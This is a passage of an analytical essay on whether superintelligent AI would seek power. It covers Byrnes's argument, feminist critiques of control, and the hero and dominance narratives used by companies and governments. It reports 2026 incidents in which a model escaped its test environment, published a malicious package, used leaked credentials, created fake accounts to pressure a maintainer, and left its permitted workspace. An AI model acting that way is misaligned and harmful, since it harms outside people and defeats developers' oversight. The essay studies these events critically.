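The toy case assumes that goals are picked at random, but a real system's goals depend on the data, rewards and tests that its developers choose. If training made room A the best room for 99 systems out of 100, turning right would be best for only one in 100, however many doors the hall had. Counting possible goals therefore doesn't give the probability that a given AI will seek power.

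A defender can answer that drawing goals at random is a model of mistakes in training. Training may miss its target slightly, and if the errors are spread evenly over possible goals, most of them will favor the choice that leaves more options open. But whether the errors are spread evenly depends on how training works, and a theorem about choices can't settle that.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, tries to answer this question for future systems in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He grants that ruthlessness is "a very specific and strange thing" to expect. But an AI that can invent new sciences, or run companies for years, doesn't find the right actions by luck, so something must explain how it finds them. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One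 is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do and then have it do the same. Such systems aren't ruthless by default, because the humans they copy aren't.

The other explanation is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, meaning that the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them. Such a search turns mild goals into harsh ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the chance that the human is happy, which drugging the human would do, and a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. Byrnes believes that imitation can't go far beyond what people already know, so whoever builds a superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism.

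"Sociopath" is a word for a human personality, so the title alone might make the essay look like the projection Pinker described. But Byrnes says the same of chess programs, which pursue their objective just as single-mindedly and harm nobody. The real disagreement with Pinker is over what evolution contributed. Pinker argues that a machine without the products of natural selection would have no wish to dominate. Byrnes points out that such a machine would also lack the social instincts that make people kind, and so would have no reluctance to harm. Both can be right about what is missing. But Byrnes's argument also depends on the claim that a strong search for results is dangerous without those instincts, which Pinker's argument doesn't address.

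Commenters on the essay attacked the claim about imitation. Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and one commenter suggested that this could produce a planner that keeps its original human-like goals. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to sort good new ideas from bad, and he thinks only consequentialism could provide it. Over the centuries, the influence of the human examples would fade. Nobody can run that experiment, and Byrnes says today's models provide no evidence of this type either way. He also reports that a larger, less pessimistic group of researchers doesn't expect ruthlessness by default, though many of them put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5 and 50 per cent.

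### The break-ins of 2026

When Pinker wrote in 2018 that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", there was little machine behaviour to argue about. That changed in the summer of 2026. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

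In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, to get its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems, apparently security firms' scanners, installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a real company's database.

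Anthropic blamed "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", in which the model explained away signs that its surroundings were real. To measure the bias, the company showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this about 1 per cent of the time. In replays where it was told plainly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

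The company was judging its own product, but others have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs of another exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run the model, which nobody had instructed to deceive anyone, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* that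 the model had earlier ruled out another method because real-world harm was "completely off the table".

Pinker, Shermer, Zador and LeCun can fairly claim that the incidents support their view of motive, since the models showed no desire to rule. Their reassurance is much harder to defend. Mythos 5 sought money and stolen credentials, and impersonated people, though no one could find any ambition behind it. Pinker's point about testing is also weaker, because Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Separate copies of the model showed that it could read the evidence correctly, so it was hardly too stupid to understand its situation.

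His "brain in a vat" argument is somewhat stronger. The model failed to win the human maintainer's cooperation, and the machines that installed its package were scanners that routinely install packages. Still, the attempt showed that an AI can seek human cooperation by lying.

The hunt for a phone number is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, even though the task had nothing to do with wealth or telephones. The task was to hack something, and stealing credentials is close to what the AI was told to do, so the incident is little evidence of what an AI would do if its job were translating novels. Anthropic's follow-up tests help a bit. In coding tasks outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its permitted workspace in 59 per cent of runs, so the recklessness wasn't confined to hacking. But those tests measured boundary-crossing, and an agent that crosses a boundary to finish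 a job isn't necessarily accumulating anything. None of this supports the part of the thesis about self-preservation, although a patient system might have reasons to hide such a motive for a long time.

The UK case is closest to what Byrnes fears. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the case with the model's notes edited before the attack to warn that it could hurt real people, the share of replays in which the model went ahead fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, and explicit proof that the developers were real raised this to just 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it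 said that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. A truly ruthless planner would have ignored the early warning too. The model's behaviour looks more like that of a person who has started something and won't admit that it was a bad idea, which both men and women do.

The strongest evidence comes from training and supports the objection that goals aren't random. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was given impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. The company released the other version, because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. It now calls removing those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a wider set of such exercises lowered the median score for biased reasoning to 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst. The newer Mythos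 5.1 never tried to leave its workspace in the coding tests, and it did something severely harmful in 33 per cent of simulated hacking challenges, against 82 per cent for Mythos 5. So developers can push a system towards the left-hand room in the toy case. They can also push it the other way by accident, because people like working with a model that doesn't give up.

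## Is the aim of controlling superintelligence itself a masculine idea?

Even if the fear of a power-seeking AI is sound, trying to control it might be the wrong response. The feminist version of this objection is that powerful men have always wanted control over nature, women and colonies, usually while claiming to protect them, and that engineers who set out to control a superintelligence are continuing the habit. Unlike Pinker, who thought there was little to fear, these critics can agree that there is plenty to fear and add that the wish for mastery is part of the cause.

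One of the bluntest statements of this view is a hoax. The scholarship it imitated is more careful and much less opposed to control.

### Whose knowledge the machine has

Alison Adam, a British scholar of computing, wrote the first book-length feminist study of how AI systems represent knowledge, *Artificial Knowing* (1998). She asked whose knowledge the engineers were treating as everybody's. Keyes and Creel (2022) retell her two main cases in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*.

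Adam's first case was Cyc, a program Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to encode the common sense that everyone supposedly shares. His engineers typed it in fact by fact. They entered, for example, that an American driver going less than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a speeding ticket, and tagged this as "knowledge" rather than "belief". Adam objected that the chance of a ticket also depends on the driver's age, race and gender, and on the car. Her second case was Soar, a problem-solving program whose strategies came from studies of people who were all young male students at one American institute of technology.

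Adam's point about speeding can be checked against police records. Her point about Soar is a warning that its sample can't show whether women solve the same puzzles in the same way.

Both points apply to alignment, where the obvious question is whose wishes an AI's goals should fit. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that alignment researchers rarely examine their assumption that they can infer values from behaviour, turn them into numbers and have a machine maximise them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) raises the question of whom AI safety is meant to save. The safety policies that AI developers publish concentrate on catastrophes, though the paper names NVIDIA's as an exception because it also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale".

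Adam also proposed programs. Legal software at the time usually predicted whether a case would succeed. Adam knew that courts had often undermined women's confidence in their own judgement, so she wanted a program that would show an injured woman similar past cases and leave the decision to her. This design limits the machine's influence and gives its user more control, so Adam's work offers little support for objecting to control as such.

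Keyes and Creel worry more about who owns the system. When critics showed that facial recognition worked badly on some groups, companies used the complaint to justify collecting images of a wider range of faces, which extended surveillance. Keyes and Creel suggest federated learning, in which many groups train a model together while each keeps its own data. They want to spread control among more people rather than give it up.

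### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" offers better material for an argument against control. It appeared in 1985, when many American feminists saw technology as a tool of patriarchy and identified women with nature. Its central figure, the cyborg, is part human and part machine, with no gender and no parents, and Haraway recommended "joint kinship with animals and machines". On this view, the control problem may be badly posed, because it assumes a clear line between the people in control and the machine they control. For example, a manager who approves whatever a chatbot recommends is formally in control but in practice follows the machine.

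In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, July 2026), the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn rereads the manifesto with admiration but thinks the blurred boundary has turned out badly for women. Deepfakes reproduce women's faces and voices without their consent. O'Gieblyn reports that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are nonconsensual pornography and that virtually all of them show women. She writes that any coherent feminist response to AI has rested almost entirely on "policing and regulation", such as laws against AI-generated abuse and campaigns that borrow the pro-choice movement's language of ownership and autonomy.

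O'Gieblyn regrets this a little, because it casts women as "dour sheriffs" and doesn't draw on Haraway's imagination. But Haraway offered few practical suggestions, and the tools she most wanted feminists to seize were stories. When AI has hurt women, feminists have mostly asked for more control over their own images and over the companies.

### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

A researcher could use Carol Cohn's approach to find out whether talk of control does harm. In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of forty-eight college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. Horrified by how calmly the experts discussed nuclear war, she stayed for a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

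*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is famous for the sexual imagery it reports. A lecturer explained that nuclear weapons give "more bang for the buck", and a naval officer invited visitors to pat a missile. But Cohn found the popular theory of "missile envy" uncomfortably reductionist, and warned that nobody can simply read a man's motives from his imagery, which comes from a wider culture. She also reported images that didn't suggest virility, such as the "Christmas tree farm", a submarine crew's name for the rows of missile silos on board.

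Cohn then learned the strategists' language. She found it fun to speak, and saw that men and women, hawks and doves, all enjoyed it. The better she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her. Its term "survivability" referred to weapons, not people. The men treated her as ignorant when she asked a question in plain English and answered at length when she used the jargon. But in the jargon she couldn't say what she meant, because the closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", a balance of weapons. Cohn argued that the vocabulary belongs to the people who would use the bombs, so anyone who speaks it stops thinking like a victim. Her explanation doesn't depend on men having a special nature, and it would apply to a female strategist too.

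Cohn's study has one observer, one centre and no comparison group. Familiarity with the subject, rather than the jargon, may have calmed her, as it calms medical students who faint at their first operation. To test this, a researcher could teach the same facts to one group in jargon and to another in ordinary English, then compare how worried the groups were.

Someone could spend a year in an AI laboratory, as Cohn did among defense intellectuals. They could start with the phrase "loss of control", which seldom specifies whose control is meant. People can only lose control they have, and most people have none over any AI company, so a nurse in Manila and a chief executive in San Francisco would be losing very different things. If newcomers ask "whose control?" in their first month and have stopped asking after a year, the vocabulary may be part of the reason. The researcher should also visit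 aircraft safety engineers, who use the same phrase about planes. If newcomers there stop asking too, the cause is probably engineering jargon in general rather than anything peculiar to superintelligence.

### The "absent human subject"

In *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025) report "an absent human subject" throughout writing on superintelligence. In their view, talk of speed, scale and efficiency crowds out vulnerability, mortality and relationships, and leaves people with a choice between a fast future and a slow one.

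Imran and colleagues rely mostly on a reading of *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes humans by the end of 2027. They treat it as a "cultural object", asking what fears it expresses rather than whether it is accurate, and interpret it with ideas from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. One forecast can't support a claim about a whole literature, and they give no rule for deciding when a human subject is present. *AI 2027* does have people in it, since its two endings depend on whether a small committee decides to slow down. Imran and colleagues could plausibly answer that they mean ordinary people with bodies and families, and a reader could count how often such people appear in *AI 2027* and in a climate forecast of similar length. The paper mentions gender only once, in a list of the tensions in the text that AI systems learn from, so critics can't use it to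 show that the discourse is masculine.

Imran and colleagues conclude that alignment should be "ethical cultivation, not command-and-control", with empathy as the goal, but their own evidence makes this hard to accept. They compare misaligned AI to manipulative people who read others' feelings well and don't care about them, and they cite experiments in which language models behaved better when they could tell they were being tested. If the comparison holds, a machine that seems kind may only be imitating kindness. This is a standard argument for safeguards that work whatever the machine's motives are, and anyone who proposes building AI around care has to address it.

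### The hoax

In 2018 Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose submitted an essay to the journal *Feminist Theory* under the invented name Stephanie Moore. It was one of twenty papers they wrote to try to show that journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields would print nonsense if it suited their politics.

In *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose write as a fictional author, Moore, who argues that engineers are building a rigid, domineering, male way of thinking into AI. She says white men foresee a machine that will treat them as they have treated everyone else, "and they are afraid". She argues that any attempt to control the machine will teach it to control others. She compares the engineers to Victor Frankenstein, who denied his creature empathy, and recommends feminist theories of knowledge that make room for the emotional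 and the irrational, concluding that "we need more fluidity".

On 17 July 2018 the journal replied that two experts had reviewed the essay, thought it "a strong piece" and suggested minor revisions. The comments at the bottom of the letter are a single sentence asking the author to shorten the essay and follow the journal's requirements, and they don't address the argument.

Moore's essay contains some plain errors that its reviewers missed. It lists Pinker among the people concerned about AI risk, shortly after quoting his "alpha-male" line, which he wrote to dismiss that concern. It also confuses two meanings of control. Its main target is an early paper by Émile Torres, which defined the control problem as ensuring that a superhuman AI improves human well-being. This is the wide sense of control in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which means alignment. A machine could satisfy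 it without taking anyone's orders, but Moore attacks Torres as if the paper had called for obedience. She does have a fair complaint about one passage, where Torres grants that a friendly superintelligence would be "something like a despot or dictator" and asks readers to set aside the bad associations of those words. That proposal is paternalistic regardless of who makes it.

The journal never accepted the essay, which was at "revise and resubmit" when the project became public in October 2018. In the magazine Areo, the hoaxers listed seven papers accepted, seven still in progress and six abandoned. They admitted that they had been wrong to expect leading gender journals to accept obvious nonsense, and that they did better once they had learned to write like scholars in the field.

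The hoaxers wrongly summarized the AI essay as recommending that AI be "given control over humanity", but Moore rejects "a superintelligent instrument of 'control'" and warns that a badly designed one would make women's oppression permanent. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Cole (2023) found that the hoaxers had similarly exaggerated several of the other papers, but did not examine this one. For instance, Pluckrose had written that one paper called for white students to be chained to the floor, when it invited them to wear light chains if they chose. Cole speculates that the hoaxers misremembered their own work in the rush to publish.

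Three gender scholars at the London School of Economics, Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda, answered that peer review depends on honesty and that journals publish articles to invite disagreement, not to certify them as true. This defence works well for reviewers who believed invented data, but less well for the AI essay, which reported no data and whose every claim a reviewer could have checked against published sources. However, the hoaxers can't show that gender journals are worse than others, because they didn't send comparable hoaxes to journals in other fields. A bad essay in favour of a view also doesn't show that the view is false.

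### Telling a reading from a parody

In this case the right vocabulary and sympathies were apparently enough to get an essay past two reviewers, so readers need another test. They can ask what evidence would count against an essay's interpretation. No evidence could count against Moore's claim that white men build AI because they are losing control of women, since a man who says he wants to cure cancer can always be hiding his real motive, perhaps even from himself. Cohn, by contrast, reported on the women who loved the jargon, and Adam made a claim about traffic tickets that could have turned out to be false.

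If the word "control" is a sign of masculine thinking, then birth control, arms control and campaigns for women's control over their own images are masculine too. A critic who wants to exempt these has to explain how they differ, and the explanation will be about who holds power over whom, which the critic should have been studying instead of the word.

Finally, a serious reading usually has some consequence that a stranger could act on. An engineer could build Adam's legal program from her description, but would not know how to implement "more fluidity". Imran and colleagues are sincere and cite real experiments, but nothing in *AI 2027* could have counted against their claim that the human subject is absent from it. In that respect their paper is closer to Moore's essay than to Cohn's.

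### Control and domination

The main reply to the feminist objection is that control and domination are different. Political philosophers such as Philip Pettit use "domination" to mean power over someone that its holder can use at will, without answering to that person. A slave owner dominates his slaves even if he is kind. Brakes control a lorry without dominating anyone. A court order that keeps a violent husband away from his wife controls him in order to end his domination of her. So it matters whether the thing under control has interests of its own, and whether the people in control answer to those they affect.

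Cohn describes a lecturer who explained nuclear deterrence by saying that he had threatened to break his seventeen-year-old son's arm if the boy turned on the television again. Deterrence is supposed to protect a country from a rival of similar strength, but the father was protecting nobody and was using his greater strength to get his way.

Safety researchers mostly want to control superintelligence in order to protect people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives their reasoning, that once someone switches on a misaligned superintelligence, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals. Extinction would harm the weak and the strong equally, but in a lesser disaster the weak would probably suffer first. They have the most to gain from a working off switch because they have the fewest other ways to protect themselves.

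But a working off switch gives power to whoever controls it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AI might dominate humanity, while an aligned one would serve its controllers, who might use it to take power secretly or to manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. Better control over the AI reduces the first danger and increases the second. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which defends human control and argues against building superintelligence at all, accuses companies and nations of chasing power while thinking of themselves as responsible stewards. This criticism is very close to the feminist complaint about mastery, though it isn't about men.

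*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that treating misaligned AI as a threat to survival unless it is "controlled and steered" helps developers avoid accountability, presumably by shifting attention from them to the machine. That is a reason to make developers accountable, for example through an outside body that can order a shutdown and must hear public complaints. Abandoning control wouldn't help, because developers would still have built the machine and would then have an excuse for whatever it did.

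The objection is harder to answer if the machine has interests. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's question of how humans can maintain control over AI "forever", and another writer's reply that "Unjust repression often leads to revolution." If an AI can be wronged, controlling it could be domination in Pettit's sense, and a person could think so without any opinion about masculinity. Parents control small children without dominating them, partly because the control is for the child's benefit and other people can step in, but also because it ends. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems have interests, and people can relax their control later but may not be able to regain it. These are good reasons to keep control now and review it regularly, but not to keep it forever.

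## How do companies and governments use stories of heroes and dominance?

People who want the power to shut down a superintelligence need to explain why they should have it. Company founders, researchers and politicians have mostly told one of two stories. In a heroic framing, one exceptional person, company or nation builds, controls or stops superintelligence. In a dominance framing, greater intelligence leads to rule over others, or someone aims to use AI to rule. Either framing can appear without the other. For example, a hero can ask governments to ban the technology, and a government can pursue dominance through committees and purchasing rules.

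### Saving the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a halt to AI research, probably fits the hero story better than anyone else in this debate. The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky has wanted to save the world since childhood, and at first meant to do it by building superintelligence. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that his "first allegiance" was to the Singularity, the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow, and not to humanity. Two years later he founded an institute to bring it about. He then decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, and has warned of this ever since.

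Yudkowsky's mission reversed, but in both versions a few very clever people see what is coming and everyone's fate depends on them. Events haven't matched this story. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at a party, and Thiel became the company's first major backer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI.

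In 2025, Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. Konstantinou's main objection is that they assume an AI that seeks some power will seek all of it. He thinks they have modelled the machine on "a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire" without saying so. He argues that wanting to cross the street doesn't make him want to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier.

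The example shows less than he thinks. A pedestrian doesn't try to conquer the city, because the effort and risk would far outweigh what he gained, just as the robot in the toy case stops turning right once the penalty is large enough. Whether conquest would also take great effort and risk for a superintelligence is the point Pinker disputed with his brain in a vat. If it wouldn't, an AI could take over for a modest reason, without being anything like a billionaire.

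Konstantinou has a better point about certainty. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, and Soares above 95. At those odds almost any precaution looks reasonable, and both men accept that enforcing a ban might mean bombing data centres, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power. Konstantinou adds that because AI needs less and less computing power, a ban would eventually have to cover machines small enough to hide, which could lead to mass surveillance. These dangers come more from the high estimates than from the heroic story, since people who didn't see themselves as heroes would face the same choice if they believed the odds were that high.

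He says he wouldn't have written the review if he thought the warning should be dismissed. His own fear is that alignment will work, and that very powerful systems will then serve a handful of executives, investors and generals. He is also pleased that Yudkowsky, who calls himself a libertarian, has ended up asking for global regulation.

### Builders as guardians

Executives have used the heroic story to justify going ahead. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that AI companies talk about catastrophe to cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and very few decision-makers. His example is Sam Altman, a "reluctant prophet" who warns of the danger but insists on pressing on because someone less responsible might get there first. Every company can make this argument about its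 rivals, so they all speed up.

O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that profit was the motive throughout. The staff may instead have believed that Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, and the episode is consistent with either explanation. It does show that the people formally responsible for restraining the hero were unable to do so.

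His claim about light regulation is shakier. He complains that governments aimed their strongest rules at large future systems, and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety information with the government. That would be an odd result for a campaign against regulation. O'Sullivan could answer that rules about hypothetical models cost companies less than rules about the workers and customers they already have. A researcher could check this by comparing what the companies spent on lobbying against each kind. (President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025.)

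In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An October 2026 essay in Prospect argues that this caused a panic, even though Bostrom and others had said much the same for years, because the public assumes that builders must know best. According to the essay, the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men ("it's always men") whose creations nobody else can understand. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the essay that journalists believe insiders too readily, whether they promise paradise or extinction, and put critics in a "sceptics box".

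Most of the famous people in AI are men, and the usual title is "godfather". It refers to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's systems. But journalists have also called the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li the "godmother of AI", and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before founding her own company.

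Hinton treats the title "godfather of AI" as an obligation. In iefimerida's *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article about a documentary and a Guardian interview, he says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to risk all of it. But LeCun, who co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*, is called a godfather of AI too, so the title doesn't show who is right about AI's dangers.

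Builders know some things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaves. Coxon's post is therefore good evidence of what the staff of AI companies believe. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which no engineer has experienced, and it doesn't show that the builders should be in charge. Hinton shares the warning, but he wants an independent authority, like the American drug regulator, to decide whether a model does more good than harm before a company releases it. He also said, in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, that Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would rather have the money.

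### Who the hero leaves out

In her 1986 essay *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction*, the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin described what hero stories omit. By her figures, early humans in temperate and tropical regions gathered 65 to 80 per cent of what they ate. Cave paintings showed the mammoth hunters instead, she argued, because it is hard to tell a gripping tale about picking wild oats. Le Guin also adopted the writer Elizabeth Fisher's idea that the first tool was probably a container for carrying food home, not a weapon.

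Le Guin compared the hero's story to a spear that flies straight from its start to a kill. In such a story, she argued, conflict is central and everyone else is there for the hero's sake. She preferred stories that work like a bag, which holds many people and things in some relation to one another. She wrote that a hero in a bag looks unimpressive, like a potato.

A story of AI told in this way would include the content moderators O'Sullivan describes, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse so that software can learn to filter them out. It would also include the man who maintained a software project during the British test of Mythos 5 and who, without help from any of the usual heroes, refused malicious code that the model was pushing him to accept.

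Le Guin was writing about fiction, where an author can choose a story's shape. An accurate story about an asteroid hitting Earth would be shaped like a spear, because the asteroid really would arrive in something like a straight line. Her essay is a reason to ask who is missing from the story of superintelligence, but that is a separate question from whether the danger is real.

### Self-flattering and true

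A warning can be true even if it flatters the person giving it. A building inspector who enjoys being the only one to notice a danger may still be right about the wiring. But self-interest weakens any part of a case that rests on taking someone's word, and this applies to all sides of this dispute.

In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, the investor Michael Burry suggests that executives talk of doom out of self-interest, either because progress has slowed and they want an excuse or because they want to raise valuations before selling shares to the public. These motives might explain what a chief executive says, but they don't explain the warnings of Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, although both got a lot of attention. Hinton makes a similar charge of self-interest against Jensen Huang, who opposed a slowdown while running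 the chipmaker Nvidia.

According to Ajker Patrika, a Bengali newspaper that relayed the same Guardian interview, Huang objected that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction was not based on any research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is a little unfair, since a bus company could calculate the risk from accident records, and passengers can wait for the next bus. Hinton concedes that nobody may know exactly how serious the risk of extinction is, but maintains that it is serious. Huang is right that the figure is a judgement, but he had no calculation either, and the lack of one doesn't make the chance small.

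The stronger evidence for concern comes from incidents that outsiders can study without relying on anyone's reputation. Hinton points to one in which hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents had not yet happened when O'Sullivan contrasted actual suffering with a "hypothetical" catastrophe.

### "Dominance" in Washington

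Governments have told the dominance story more openly than companies have. In January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an executive order on AI. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), gave the aim as sustaining and enhancing "America's dominance in AI" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, June 2026) refers to "our global AI dominance", and a fact sheet on that order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), describes a future in which the country "continues to dominate globally".

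The Trump administration uses the word "dominance" for AI, but it also set up a National Energy Dominance Council and issued an order on "drone dominance". In business, a dominant firm is the one that sells the most. Officials use "dominance" and "leadership" almost interchangeably in the 2025 fact sheet, and nothing in it suggests ruling over anybody. This use is quite different from domination in Pettit's sense.

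Mother Jones quotes posts from a Pentagon research office declaring that the United States would be "AI DOMINANT" and that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" NDTV reports that Trump has said whoever wins the AI race wins the world. These claims resemble Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but they leave out his question of whether the winner would be a country or the machine.

In September 2026 Trump cast the president as the hero, writing on Truth Social that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also promised to appoint an AI czar, a post for which "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!" Mother Jones compares this picture of AI to a large, dangerous dog that only a masculine owner can control. Trump didn't mention manhood in the post, but he treated strength and cleverness as the qualifications for ruling, much as Plato treated cleverness.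 Altman bases his claim to be a guardian on understanding the machine, whereas Trump claimed that his own qualities would be enough.

The administration's policy was less personal than the post. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes its four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest. The commitments are voluntary, though according to the text, codifying them in law may make sense over time.

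RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), by a conservative supporter of the policy with thirty years' experience in regulated industries, praises the White House's "heroic new splash image" for the occasion. It also points out that the accord contains no standards for an auditor to apply.

### The order that renamed AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the same day, and the Federal Register published it on 2 October. He had already asked his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

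The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, requires executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The order places no requirements on private companies and has no penalties.

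The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of objectives that humans define. A spam filter therefore counts as Super Intelligence, and so does the chess program that fails Bostrom's test for superintelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects what the most advanced systems can do, though only Congress can enact one.

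In a fact sheet, the White House argued that the name "Super Intelligence" conveys the technology's "true capabilities", while "AI" suggests mere imitation of human intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a fuller version in Russian, adds that the new name will keep agencies focused on expanding the technology and using it to benefit Americans. So the White House, like its critics, holds that a framing can change what officials do. The Hindustan Times gives a simpler motive, which is to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

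Hinton objected in his Guardian interview. Common Dreams quotes him saying that superintelligence has meant "smarter than people" for at least twenty years, and that "You can’t make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people." Trump is partly right about "artificial", which can mean fake, as in "artificial flowers", but it can also mean man-made, as in "artificial light". Hinton is right about the definition, since the order covers the same machines as before.

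The change also makes it harder for officials to warn about a system that outdoes people in nearly every domain, because they must now use the same word for that system and for a chatbot that helps with passport renewals. Readers will have to work out from the context which one a federal document refers to, and journalists who quote the document may pass the confusion on.

The order tells a story in which the nation is the hero, but it never mentions dominance. According to its opening section, American scientists named the field and laid its foundations. The section doesn't mention Turing or Good, who were British.

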